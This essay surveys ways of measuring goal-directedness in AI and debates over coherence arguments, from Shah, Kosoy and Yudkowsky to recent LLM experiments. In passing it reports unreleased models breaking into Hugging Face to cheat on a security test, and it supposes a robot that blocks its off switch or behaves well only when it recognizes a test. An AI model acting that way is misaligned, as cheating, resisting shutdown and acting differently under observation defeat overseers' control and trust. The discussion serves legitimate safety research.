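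The triangle also made 100 random moves, and the calculation gave a 92% probability that it was a device. But neither kind of explanation predicted the moves as well as guessing at random among the four directions. The method has no option for "neither", so the 92% means only that the device explanations predicted the moves slightly less badly than the other kind.

Penalizing length alone also creates a problem. A device program can contain a general-purpose planner and a goal, so the shortest device description is longer than the agent description by at most the length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues suggested penalizing devices for computing time as well. Agents' planning would still go unpenalized, so everything might then look like an agent. To counter this, they suggested doubling the penalty on the length of the goal. Whether a system counts as an agent therefore depends a good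 deal on what the observer decides to penalize.

### Kosoy's definition

Kosoy put computing costs into the definition from the start. The idea is that a system has goal-directed intelligence if its goal is simple to state but hard to achieve. Let *C* be a measure of complexity that adds up the length of a program and the logarithms of the time and memory it needs. A policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least *g* if there are a utility function *U* and some starting beliefs such that every policy that does at least as well by *U*, given those beliefs, satisfies

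*C*(policy) ≥ *C*(*U*) + complexity of the beliefs + *g*.

As an invented example, suppose the aim of checkmate and the rules of chess have a combined complexity of 100, and the simplest program that plays as well as a certain engine has a complexity of 300. The engine then has a *g* of at least 200. Shah's utility function is about as complex as the policy, so it leaves *g* near zero. Making a program needlessly complicated doesn't raise *g* either, because the score is based on the simplest program that does as well.

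Kosoy expected high scores to be rare among policies chosen at random and listed the difficulty of calculating *g* among the open problems. A commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023*, an overview of Kosoy's research program, noted that some very agentic programs might get a low score on ADAM, another measure from the program, because explicit optimization algorithms are simple.

These two approaches measure how well a goal explains a system's behavior. A strong chess engine should score highly on both, but neither would show whether it has a preference about being switched off.

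### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, asked how much better a goal predicts a system's behavior than blind guessing does. For a utility function *U*, they define the maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) of a policy π as

MEG(π) = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( log π′(*d* | *x*) − log 1/*n* ) ].

The sum covers all the system's decisions. For each decision, *d* is the action the system takes, *x* is the information it has, and *n* is the number of options. E is the average over what the system actually does. The first logarithm measures how well a model policy π′ predicts the action, and the second measures how well a uniform guess does. Subtracting the second gives a score of zero to a goal that predicts the action no better than guessing.

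MacDermott and colleagues derive the model policies from the utility function by taking, for each possible level of expected utility, the most random policy that achieves it. This allows for incompetent agents as well as perfect ones, and assumes nothing about an agent beyond how well it does. When there is only one decision, the model policy π′ chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × the action's expected utility). At β = 0 it picks at random, and as β grows it picks the best action more reliably.

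In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and then goes left or right. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1, and missing it −1. The last row of the table applies the same formula to a mouse that ignores the cheese.

| What the mouse does | Best prediction from wanting (or avoiding) cheese | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes toward the cheese | Toward it, for certain | log 1 − log ½ = log 2 ≈ 0.69 |
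| Goes toward it 80% of the time | Toward it with probability 0.8 (β = log 2) | −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19 |
| Chooses at random | Either way with probability ½ | 0 |
| Always goes away from it | Away from it, for certain | 0.69 |
| Always goes left | Either way with probability ½ | 0 |

The −0.50 in the second row is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2. The mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the top score because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, since always avoiding the cheese is no more accidental than always finding it. They mention that one could add a minus sign to the scores of systems that do worse than chance.

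Doubling the utilities or adding a constant to them doesn't change the score, and a system always scores zero toward something it can't affect. But the maximum score depends on the size of the task. A mouse that makes ten such choices can score up to 10 log 2, or about 6.9, so scores from different tasks aren't directly comparable.

If the system's goal is unknown, a researcher can search through many utility functions and report the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues did this with a small neural network in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in one corner and has to reach another without being blown off a cliff between them.

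They first took good policies and made them act at random part of the time. With 10%, 50% and 90% random moves, the scores toward the actual reward were 2.4, 0.20 and almost zero. The best utility function that the search found scored 26.1, 2.9 and 0.09 on the same policies. So a utility function that nobody had specified could predict a slightly random agent's behavior much better than the actual reward could.

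They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four, and measured the best policy for each version.

| Squares in the goal | Score toward the actual reward | Highest score found by searching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Scores toward the actual reward mostly fell, because more policies do well at an easy task, so doing well is weaker evidence of trying. The other scores stayed high because the agent kept heading for the nearest goal squares, as if it wanted only those. In the first row, the search did worse than the known reward. The search isn't guaranteed to find the best utility function, so its result is only a lower bound.

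### The agent that likes the letter "A"

The mouse that always goes left is much like Shah's agent that likes the letter "A". The mouse scores zero toward the cheese. But if utility can depend on the action, a function that gives 1 for going left predicts the mouse perfectly, and the score rises to log 2. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score toward its own actions if the class of utility functions is rich enough. They avoid this by choosing variables that exclude the actions, such as the states in CliffWorld.

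As with the coherence arguments, this restriction requires someone to decide which differences matter. A language model's actions are the words it writes, so MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring its goal-directedness toward its own text wouldn't be very insightful. The chosen variables can also leave out too much. If an observer records only the cheese, a mouse that is looking for water may score zero, and the observer will miss its goal. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a score as evidence from a particular set of variables, and a low score doesn't necessarily mean that there is no goal.

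### Is there an objective fact to measure?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that this dependence on the observer's choices can't be removed. Suppose the grid contains no cheese. No route is then better than any other, so a mouse searching for cheese and one wandering around both score zero. That score accurately reflects the evidence but doesn't capture the difference between the mice.

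They also ask how precisely to state a goal. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Anyone who tries to settle this by testing the mouse in more situations has to choose which ones, and outside a toy grid there is no obvious limit to how many there are.

Other agents make the calculation harder. If two mice are competing for the cheese, one may walk away because it can't smell the cheese or because it is bluffing, and the other has to guess which. Each mouse's best choice depends on the other's. Methods for solving such problems exist, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

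Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system may not help either. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is fairly weak evidence that goals can't be found inside a system, since another way of reading the networks might have worked, as Rajcic and Søgaard partly acknowledge.

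Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness only describes how well a modeling framework fits a system, and they would rather watch how behavior develops in realistic simulations. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) similarly argues that agency in general depends on arbitrary commitments, such as where one draws the boundary between an agent and its environment. That seems right, but it doesn't make the measures useless. Speed is also relative to a frame of reference, and a pedestrian still has good reason to care how fast a car is moving relative to the road. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools, provided people state the assumptions.

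### Do language models try their best?

Most of these measures have difficulty separating a system that isn't trying from one that isn't able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, addressed this by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve. Shah was one of the co-authors. They define goal-directedness as

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

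For example, suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random towers average 15 cm, and the model could average 18 cm by using its abilities fully. If it averages 17 cm, its score is 2/3. A clumsy model can still score 1 if it uses its abilities fully. No one has to search for a utility function, because the prompt specifies the goal.

In the experiment, the models could measure each block as often as they liked, but the measurements had a typical error of 10%. To find out what a model was capable of, the researchers first asked it only to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations of a builder that made the same errors and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. In other tasks, the models had to divide the blocks into two towers of similar height, or build the towers despite random interference and distracting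 excerpts from Wikipedia.

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with three to five blocks and 30 runs of each task. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, but it took only one of each and built a worse tower than it could have. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not nearly enough to make it fully goal-directed.

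The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score measures a fairly stable property of them. Long prompts didn't explain most of the shortfall, since the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps in one long conversation. But the method assumes that models try hard on the small tasks, so a model that made equally little effort on every task would score as fully goal-directed. All of these models are also old, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

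Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, also looked at what was happening inside a model. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, find its way to a goal square on grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. It made more mistakes on larger grids and grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When it needed a key to open a door, it always fetched the key. When there was no door to open, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from games to associate keys with progress.

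They then trained a small classifier to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's internal activity. It got around 70% of the squares right and usually placed the goal close to its true position. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been correct on the reconstructed map. This suggests that the model was often heading for the goal but was wrong about where things were. Some of these moves may fit the reconstructed map by chance, since there are only four possible moves. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one. Changing the activity in a single layer also didn't change what the model did, so the researchers haven't shown that it uses this map to choose its moves.

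### Measuring something dangerous

Everitt and colleagues consider excessive goal-directedness a prerequisite for an AI to use unsafe means in pursuit of a longer-term goal. They point out that many ethical principles call for only partial goal-directedness. Making money is good, for example, but not by fraud. Their experiment didn't offer the models anything like fraud, so a high score is evidence of diligence but not of ruthlessness. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt, while people concerned about AI risk mostly worry about other goals.

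Researchers could learn more about danger from MEG if they chose the right variable. Suppose a robot can block its off switch or leave it alone, and the variable is whether the robot stays on. If it blocks the switch in 80% of trials, it scores 0.19, the same as the mouse that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. A robot that always leaves the switch alone would score higher, at 0.69, so this test needs the version of MEG with a minus sign.

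Such a test might also detect long-term goals early. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a system's decisions affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, the system is at least as goal-directed toward the earlier outcome as toward the later one. An agent trying to control how things stand next week will therefore also show signs of trying to control how they stand tomorrow, provided that researchers measure the right things.

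However, the score covers only the situations in which the robot is observed. MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a different first move leads them into different surroundings. Arghal and colleagues point out that deception is also a problem. A robot that leaves its off switch alone only when it recognizes a test would get the same score in the laboratory as one that never blocks the switch.

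## Will developers and training supply the goals that coherence does not?

The argument about AI risk concerns machines that nobody has built yet, so researchers cannot measure them. Predicting whether they will have goals requires some idea of who will build them and how. Shah had left this question out of his objection to coherence arguments. In his next post, in January 2019, he argued that people would probably build goal-directed AI by default.

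He thought it still mattered where the goals came from. If they followed from intelligence alone, no design could avoid them. But if they come from what developers want and how they train their systems, people who expect goal-directed AI to cause a catastrophe can look for designs that do the same work without long-term goals, or try to convince other researchers of the danger.

### Why developers might want goals

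The simplest argument is that people have goals and will build AI to help achieve them. Shah replied that this only shows that a person and an AI *together* will pursue a goal. For example, a person could decide each morning what the AI should do, and the AI could plan only as far as that evening, though he warned that very powerful planning over even one day is probably unsafe. He also granted that if the AI is much more intelligent than its user, the user will probably do best to delegate most or all decisions to it, and the AI could then look mostly goal-directed.

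Shah was more impressed by the argument that goals let a machine outdo its makers. AlphaGo's 37th move in one of its 2016 games became famous because human players hadn't thought of it, and pursuing a goal is one of the few known ways for AI to find ideas that people haven't had. He still wanted people to look for alternatives. They might teach a machine to reason like a human and let it think for much longer than a human could, or build one that stays unsure what its user wants and asks when its options differ greatly.

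Shah guessed that the first AI to exceed human performance would come from reinforcement learning. In theory, an agent trained this way maximizes its total reward for the rest of time, which seems like a long-term goal, but the agents of 2019 mostly repeated what had worked before and did badly in unfamiliar situations. They also learned in episodes, such as single games, so he expected them to consider nothing beyond the end of an episode.

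A developer could use longer episodes, but gathering experience would then take much longer. If one episode is five years of running a company and an agent needs 10,000 episodes, it needs 50,000 years of experience. Shah didn't expect training on shorter stretches to solve this, because the agent would have to generalize well from them to the whole job. He therefore suspected that building an AI chief executive would require some other method, which might not produce a goal-directed system. About a year later, he thought reinforcement learning was more likely to succeed than he had before.

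One commenter doubted that episodes would limit what a system cares about. Training searches for whatever internal settings earn reward, and it might find a system that wants something in general, including in later episodes. Shah answered that training would select against such a system, because if it spent an episode making money to use later, it would earn no reward in the meantime. This selection pressure applies to a system that gives up reward now for the sake of later, but not to one that cares about the distant future and also earns full reward in every episode.

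Shah gave less weight to the fact that the intelligent creatures we know of have goals. Humans are a sample of one, though animals such as octopuses, whose nervous systems evolved very differently from ours, may make it a little larger. But evolution produced all of them by a fairly stupid blind search, and developers can use other methods. The argument mostly made him wary of creating AI by evolutionary search.

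Shah also considered the argument that a goal makes a machine more predictable. He can't predict which moves the chess champion Magnus Carlsen would play against him, but he can predict that Carlsen would win. He didn't see why this was a reason to build such a machine. If goal-directed AI tends to cause catastrophes, being able to predict them more easily doesn't justify building it. Developers also know far more about their own system than just its goal, so they can usually make better predictions without treating it as a goal-seeker.

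Wei Dai added that concerns about trust could give people reasons to build AI with goals. People can be corrupted or manipulated, and their values can drift, so they may want an AI with a fixed goal as protection. A group whose members don't fully trust each other might build an AI that they can all verify represents a combination of their values. Others would then have to join such arrangements or find an equally efficient way to cooperate. People might also trust an AI with explicit values more than one that a distant stranger controls.

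### Can an AI borrow its goals?

One of Shah's examples of a capable agent that isn't goal-directed was an AI that imitates a person. Dai objected that if the person has goals, the AI seemingly has to do the same sort of reasoning to predict what they would do in an unfamiliar situation, and then it is goal-directed too. If the AI can't handle unfamiliar situations, it is more like a tool than an agent.

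Shah replied that such an AI would only be deferring to someone else. If he pursues X and then switches to Y, an assistant aligned with him switches too, so it has no reason to defend X against him.

Another commenter pointed out that this depends on whether the AI keeps learning. If a developer trains a network on someone who is pursuing X and then freezes it, the network will probably continue to pursue X after the person has stopped. Shah agreed and said he had been imagining a system that keeps learning. If such a system came across a resource it had never seen a human deal with, it would take the resource only if it was fairly confident that the human would. Otherwise, it might try to find out what the human would do. But he admitted that imitation learning in 2019 didn't work like this, and such an imitator might take the resource, leave it alone or burn it.

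As humans become more capable, they get better at achieving their own goals, whereas an imitator should only get better at imitating the human it started with. This seems to be the best reason to think imitation is safer, though it holds only if the system learned to imitate.

### Services instead of one agent

Shah (2019), in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, described other designs that might do useful work without pursuing a single long-term goal. One would take instructions in ordinary language and interpret them with common sense. If someone sends it for coffee and then changes their mind, it won't resist, because it understands that people don't want it to. Shah thought a machine could probably learn these norms much more easily than human values, since most people pick them up very accurately. He also listed corrigible AI, which roughly means AI that helps people correct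 it, and referred readers to the researcher Paul Christiano for an explanation.

Drexler's proposal, called Comprehensive AI Services, would divide the work among many systems. In Shah's illustration, one service is trained to spend an hour producing a good long-term plan. Another takes the plan, carries out the next step for an hour, and leaves instructions for the step after that. Each service may have a goal, but the goal ends with its hour. A project that runs day and night for a year would take 8,760 such shifts, and no single shift would be trying to optimize the year. (Grace notes that Drexler also makes an argument related to Shah's objection.)

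The whole arrangement could still have a long-term goal. Ngo thought a collection of AI systems could be highly goal-directed even if none of its members was, and a series of shifts following one plan seems like a possible example. Shah acknowledged that one could describe the services as maximizing their combined reward over all time. One could also say the common-sense machine's goal is to follow orders without doing anything humans would consider crazy. He didn't want those versions, because they raise the old worry about getting the goal slightly wrong. He hoped for systems that are safe because of how they reason, with no utility function to get wrong. He said people didn't yet know enough to rule such systems out, though he didn't claim to know how to build them.

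Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, suggested two more designs in the comments. One is an oracle that answers questions without modeling the effects of its answers. It couldn't manipulate anyone, because manipulation requires predicting the effects of one's words. The other is a model of the world that people can browse like an encyclopedia. A user could look up the causes of Alzheimer's disease, or enter a hypothetical political movement and see how journalists and politicians would probably react. Byrnes called building the oracle an open problem, and the browsable model depends on someone making an AI's knowledge easy to read.

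Dai was about equally pessimistic about AI with goals and AI without them. People already had a body of theory about goal-directed agents, while a theory of corrigibility would have to start from scratch and might not be possible. Goal-directed agents are also efficient without extra work. Developers of the alternatives have to make their systems both safe and efficient, and competition may push developers back toward something like a goal-directed agent. The alternatives also mostly keep humans involved, so they inherit human weaknesses such as being easy to manipulate.

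Shah was more optimistic. He argued that a machine that might cause a catastrophe is less economically efficient than it looks. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a machine would earn $100 million but has a 1% chance of doing $20 billion of damage. The expected damage is $200 million, so a safe machine that earns less is the better investment. The argument works only if the developers believe the 1% estimate and have to pay for the damage. Shah recognized that people might underestimate the danger, or build the machine anyway because they were in a race, but he hoped that the relevant people could be persuaded.

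### Agents too large to build

Physical limits might also push developers toward goals. The commenter who corrected Shah's construction pointed out that a policy with no pattern would need an impossibly large look-up table. For a robot that chooses between two moves at each step, the table has 1,023 entries for ten steps and about 2 × 10⁸¹ for 270, more than the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

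Any AI that people build must therefore be far simpler than that. The commenter thought this made it harder to build agents that aren't coherent in an intuitive sense, and that the argument from coherence to goals basically works once one considers how much computation an agent needs. A simple agent has to treat many histories as equivalent, which brings it closer to caring about states of the world. The commenter compared this to Yudkowsky's example of an agent that understands mathematics except that it believes 2 + 2 = 5. That belief conflicts with so many others that keeping it would take a lot of extra machinery.

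Shah answered that the analogy was about beliefs and that having consistent beliefs is quite different from having a goal. He accepted the broader point to the extent that it was an argument about economic efficiency.

The limit on size rules out enormous tables, but plenty of small programs have no goal either. "Choose the action whose name starts with A" fits in one line, and a random number generator needs only a few. Simplicity is therefore a reason to expect a pattern in what a machine does, but it doesn't explain why that pattern would be a goal. The commenter also claimed that *general* intelligence requires goals, given the limits of the physical world. In the end, the commenter suspected that the real disagreement was about how far developers can depart from goal-directedness and how much performance they lose by doing so.

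### Yudkowsky answers

Yudkowsky responded under Shah's post in the second half of 2026, because people were arguing about it again on Twitter. He wrote that the objection seemed to completely miss how the argument works. The fruit trader story is the theory, he argued, and in practice almost any reinforcement learning that grades later outcomes will give lower grades to strategies that go in circles. Natural selection does the same to living things, which is why animals mostly behave as if they had ranked desires. An agent could in principle have an infinitely strong preference for histories that contain circular trades, but training would remove that preference.

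Suppose a developer trains the fruit trader and grades it on the value of what it holds after ten rounds of offers. A trader that goes around the circle every time ends up with the same apple but 30 cents less than one that refuses. Refusing gets the better grade, so training makes refusal more common. Shah's construction still supplies a utility function for the circular trader, but training no longer produces that trader.

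The result of training depends on what the developer rewards. If the developer rewarded the number of completed trades, the same training would produce a trader that keeps trading in a circle until its money runs out. So Yudkowsky's argument depends on a fact about developers, that they reward results in the world.

His example was an incident from July 2026, which Willison (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. During a test of their security skills, unreleased OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face to cheat on the test. Yudkowsky saw this as what training produces in practice, instead of agents with arbitrary preferences about histories. The incident fits the idea that models trained on results come to prioritize the result over the intended way of getting it. It is much weaker evidence about whether those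 models have consistent preferences in general, or have any goals once the test is over.

### The missing half of the argument

The main reply came from a commenter who appears to be Byrnes. He divided the argument for risk into two parts:

1. Outcomes are what matters to the agent, for some reason that the argument has to supply.
2. If outcomes are what matters to the agent, then a highly competent agent will seek things like resources and survival.

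On this reading, Shah was saying only that people need both parts. Without the first, they can't rule out an agent that most wants to avoid all planning and act at random. Such an agent won't try to take over anything, however competently it satisfies that desire. Yudkowsky's point about training is a good way to supply the first part. Byrnes added that developers already train AI this way, especially in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a model earns reward when a checker confirms that it has, say, solved a mathematics problem or written working code.

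Byrnes shared Yudkowsky's expectation that powerful AI will by default care almost exclusively about outcomes, and he thought there were many reasons for it. But no theorem guarantees it, and he considered this an important opportunity for people trying to make AI safe. He also thought that Yudkowsky, in his earlier writings, tended to assume this expectation was right without defending it, and that this was an oversight rather than a simplification for beginners.

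The commenter who called Shah's title false pointed out that Shah had made an exception for reward maximizers. Developers now train AI systems to roughly maximize reward, so Shah's post doesn't rule out strong arguments for expecting these systems to have goals.

After Byrnes defended the title, his critic replied that "coherence arguments" was the best available name for a wide family of arguments, including Yudkowsky's, and that anyone who wanted to narrow the term should at least propose another name for the family. Byrnes answered that Yudkowsky's comment contained two claims. The first is that developers will keep using long tasks and verifiable rewards, which select for agents that are good at bringing about outcomes. The second is that agents that are very good at this will act like utility maximizers, with consistent preferences. He said that people had always used the term for the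 second claim and never for the first, which is a forecast about what companies will do.

Much of this disagreement is about terminology, but Byrnes's distinction between a theorem about preferences and a forecast about training is useful whichever terms people use. The forecast could turn out wrong if developers changed their methods, as people who fear goal-directed AI would like them to, but the theorem would still hold.

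### A classroom stock market

Byrnes illustrated the gap with a pretend stock market in a high school class. The students don't care how much fake money they end up with, but they care a lot about getting the prices to show funny numbers such as 69 and 666. He said this market will have huge and obvious opportunities for profit that nobody takes. If a share will be worth $40 at the end of the lesson and students keep buying it at $69, anyone who sells to them makes $29 a share, but the profit is no use to a student who doesn't want fake money.

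The critic answered that these students would soon run out of money, leaving most of the trading to players who happened to follow more coherent procedures. A market therefore selects for coherence even if nobody is trying to be coherent, as long as the players vary a little.

This is a good point about markets, because money gives players influence over later prices whether or not they value it. It resembles the last of Grace's three routes to coherence, in which coherent agents win out in competition. But the point depends on players being unable to buy once they run out of money. If the teacher gave everyone more money every minute, the funny prices could last until the bell. The critic's answer also explains which players come to dominate the market, but it doesn't explain what any of them wants.

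Byrnes thought the whole dispute was about what the AI wants. He thought people should openly discuss the gap between coherence and goals, and spend most of their time on whether and how something fills it. Competition between developers, the details of current training methods, or a single developer's carelessness might fill it. Each of these arguments has counterarguments, and none of them is about decision theory.

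In a separate discussion, Byrnes considered AI that cares partly about outcomes and partly about other things, such as how it acts along the way. One commenter objected that he hadn't specified how the AI would trade one off against the other. Without that, it is easy to imagine a different compromise for each situation and conclude that the design is safe in all of them. Giving the AI one utility function for some situations and another for the rest doesn't help, because while it is using the first, it has a reason to rewrite itself to use the first everywhere. The commenter also expected that a utility function with the properties Byrnes wanted would be quite complicated, so training would be unlikely to find it.

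Byrnes conceded that he hadn't written down a concrete utility function, but he saw no obstacle in principle, since a single function can include the other preferences. Another participant thought one could narrow down the goals of advanced AI before considering coherence. Developers want AI that is useful for particular tasks and can overcome a very wide range of obstacles, and few kinds of preferences are compatible with both. This participant also expected advanced AI to care about more than outcomes.

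### Do more capable models behave more coherently?

If training removes incoherence, better-trained and more capable systems should show less of it. An informal survey from 2023 suggested the opposite. A handful of people ranked 60 items, including AI models, animals, humans and organizations, by intelligence or by coherence, and the items ranked more intelligent tended to be ranked less coherent.

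The ratings are not very reliable. Raters disagreed a good deal about coherence, and only two of the five who ranked intelligence placed GPT-3 above an oak tree. Readers also questioned what "coherence" meant in the survey. One noted that its author had put a thermostat in the extremely coherent corner of a graph, as if simple reactions to a stimulus counted as coherence. A thirsty oak tree wouldn't pull a lever that dispenses water, though a rat might learn to. The tree seems coherent only because its behavior is easy to describe. More intelligent things also act in a wider variety of situations, so they have more opportunities to look inconsistent. A list of well-known organizations is likely to leave out those that are neither clever nor well coordinated, which by itself can make the two qualities look opposed.

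In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues used a definition closer to the VNM theorem. They repeatedly asked language models to choose between two described outcomes, then looked for a single set of utilities that fitted the answers. As models became more capable, the fit improved and circular preferences became rarer, appearing in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes for the largest models. Random answers would be circular for a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible ways to answer the three pairwise questions are circular.

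Unlike Shah's construction, this result isn't trivial. With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs, and most ways of answering them fit no ranking. The researchers chose the outcomes, so contradictory answers couldn't be explained away as preferences about some detail of the model's own history. But choosing between two sentences has no consequences for the model. In freer decisions, the largest models picked the outcome with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time. The study supports the claim that capable models have increasingly orderly stated preferences, and gives weaker support to the claim that they act on them.

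*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Hägele and colleagues, measured something else, namely how models fail. If someone gives a model the same task many times, its errors have two sources. Bias is the part that repeats in every attempt, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. The study defines incoherence as

variance / (bias² + variance).

Suppose the right answer is 0. A model that always answers 3 has an incoherence of 0, because its error never changes. A model that answers 3 half the time and −3 the other half has an incoherence of 1, because its answers average to the right answer. Both have an average squared error of 9, but the first looks like a system that reliably pursues the wrong target, and the second like one that can't pursue any target reliably.

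Hägele and colleagues tested models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. As the models reasoned or acted for longer, their failures became more incoherent. Larger models tended to be more coherent on easy tasks, but on hard ones they were often no more coherent than smaller models, and sometimes less. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an optimizer step by step. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the networks learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it consistently.

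A model can become less erratic overall even as variance makes up a larger share of its error. Suppose a small model has an error of 10, of which 4 is variance, and a larger one has an error of 2, of which 1.2 is variance. Incoherence rises from 40% to 60%, but the larger model's random error is less than a third of the smaller one's. Yudkowsky's argument implies that training will remove waste where it lowers reward, and a model that makes fewer random and systematic mistakes is consistent with that. The study is more of a problem for people who expect the remaining failures of advanced AI to come mainly from steadily pursuing a wrong goal.

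The two studies are compatible, because a model can rank outcomes consistently and still carry out a long task haphazardly. Neither measures whether a model would seek resources or resist being switched off.

One reader of the 2023 survey suggested defining general competence as intelligence multiplied by coherence. An agent with an intelligence of 10 and a coherence of 0.5 would score 5, and would lose to an agent with an intelligence of 6 and a coherence of 0.9, which would score 5.4. Developers train for general competence, because a brilliant system that keeps undoing its own work doesn't sell. This reader still expected the first very capable AI systems to be about as incoherent as people are. Another reader didn't find that reassuring, since people are coherent enough to have taken over the planet from other species.

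## Where did the main participants end up?

Shah never withdrew his proof, but he changed his mind about what kind of AI people would probably build. In the LessWrong review at the end of 2019, Kosoy interpreted him as arguing that the best way to solve alignment is to design AI without goals. Shah answered that he might have believed this when he wrote his posts, though he doubted it, and that he certainly didn't believe it now.

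He changed his forecast because of reinforcement learning with large neural networks, which he hadn't originally expected to lead to general intelligence. By the time of the review he thought this was more plausible, and he thought the method was likely, though not beyond reasonable doubt, to produce strongly goal-directed systems. Earlier in the same exchange he had said that this wasn't clear, so he seems to have held the view loosely. His proof has no bearing on which training methods will work, so he could revise his forecast without giving up the proof.

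Kosoy also accepted the proof, but argued that if a theorem lets any behavior count as maximizing utility, researchers should look for a better setting and better assumptions for studying goals. Kosoy saw agents with goals as both the main source of danger and the most straightforward defense, because a powerful agent with the goals people want could protect them from other AI. Protecting them would require long, sophisticated plans for the physical world, and Kosoy considered the ability to make such plans goal-directed almost by definition. Kosoy also warned that a system could develop goals even if its designers hadn't intended it to.

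Shah also wanted AI that finds actions with good long-term consequences, but he didn't think it had to carry them out itself. Kosoy described the designs Shah had mentioned as learning to plan by imitating people, though Shah said his intuitions didn't depend on imitation. Kosoy thought such designs would be enough only if AI couldn't gain a decisive advantage over humanity until it could simulate people accurately, for long periods and faster than real time. People could then build imitators first and have them solve the rest of the safety problem. If weaker AI could already gain that advantage, the imitators would come too late. Even in the favorable case, Kosoy expected agents with bad goals to win if somebody deployed them before the defenses were ready.

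### How much pressure?

Grace restated her conclusion on AI Impacts in April 2021, soon after her exchange with Shah. She now said the pressure toward goal-directedness applies only to systems that are already slightly goal-directed, and she allowed that it might be so weak that it often makes no difference.

She thought that something like four conditions had to hold before an inconsistency would lead a system to change itself:

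- The system can detect the inconsistency.
- The realistic chance of loss is large enough to make fixing it a priority.
- The system treats the loss as a reason to change, and doesn't conclude that losing money is good because each trade was.
- The system can alter its own preferences.

The fruit trader could easily fail these conditions. If it sees only the current offer, it never notices that its trades go in a circle. If it meets such a customer once in ten years, three cents aren't worth the trouble. And if its developers froze its program after training, it can't change its preferences. The developers could change them instead, but Grace found it less clear that coherence would then add anything to their ordinary wish for a machine that shares their goals.

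Grace's 2022 essay *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* treats the strength of the pressure toward goal-directedness as an open empirical question. Researchers would have to find out how quickly that pressure changes a given system and how much goal-directedness a catastrophe requires. Grace suggested that businesses might be content with systems that pursue goals only loosely rather than maximize utility.

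Turner also came to speak of pressures. In a discussion under Shah's post, a reader suggested that Turner's theorems don't rule out the twitching robot and show only that its reward function is unusual. Turner agreed. He acknowledged the objection that developers don't draw reward functions at random, but thought it mattered little because the theorems can still teach us a lot about the underlying pressures. How much it matters depends on what developers reward, which the theorems don't determine.

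### A regularity behind effective planning

Ngo had concluded in 2019 that people should stop using formal coherence to predict what real machines will do. Yudkowsky thought coherence lay behind anything that gets difficult things done. In September 2021, the two began a series of conversations on Discord, with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) as moderator.

Yudkowsky said that essays such as *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* hadn't been enough to teach his view. He now mostly spoke of *consequentialism*, meaning a search for actions whose results score high on some measure. A person placed in different environments gets food in each, so something in them must be selecting movements that lead to food, whatever else it does. A cat that catches mice also selects such movements, although it probably plans very little and got most of its skill from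 evolution and from adjusting after failed hunts.

People are only partly consequentialist, but Yudkowsky claimed that the consequentialist parts of their thinking are what make them effective. He compared anyone who hopes to build a capable mind without such parts to an inventor who says thermodynamics doesn't apply to his perpetual motion machine because it isn't one of the idealized engines in the textbook.

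Ngo suggested that following rules, or being obedient, might come as naturally to a mind as pursuing outcomes. Yudkowsky replied that the world is too complicated for rule books. If 20 yes-or-no facts affect how a robot should fetch coffee, a complete rule book needs an entry for each of 1,048,576 combinations, whereas a robot that can predict results needs only the goal. Ngo accepted this, but the argument doesn't rule out obedience, because a robot could also predict results in order to obey. Yudkowsky thought obedience would be much harder to train into a machine than a goal like making paperclips.

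Ngo also asked whether a system could produce plans without being consequentialist, much as part of the brain recognizes objects without pursuing anything. Yudkowsky called this a request for "nonwet water", arguing that a plan is a route to some result, so anything that picks out good plans is selecting by results. He said that a planner whose plans led to outcomes that didn't rank high on any scale would lie on the ground twitching at random.

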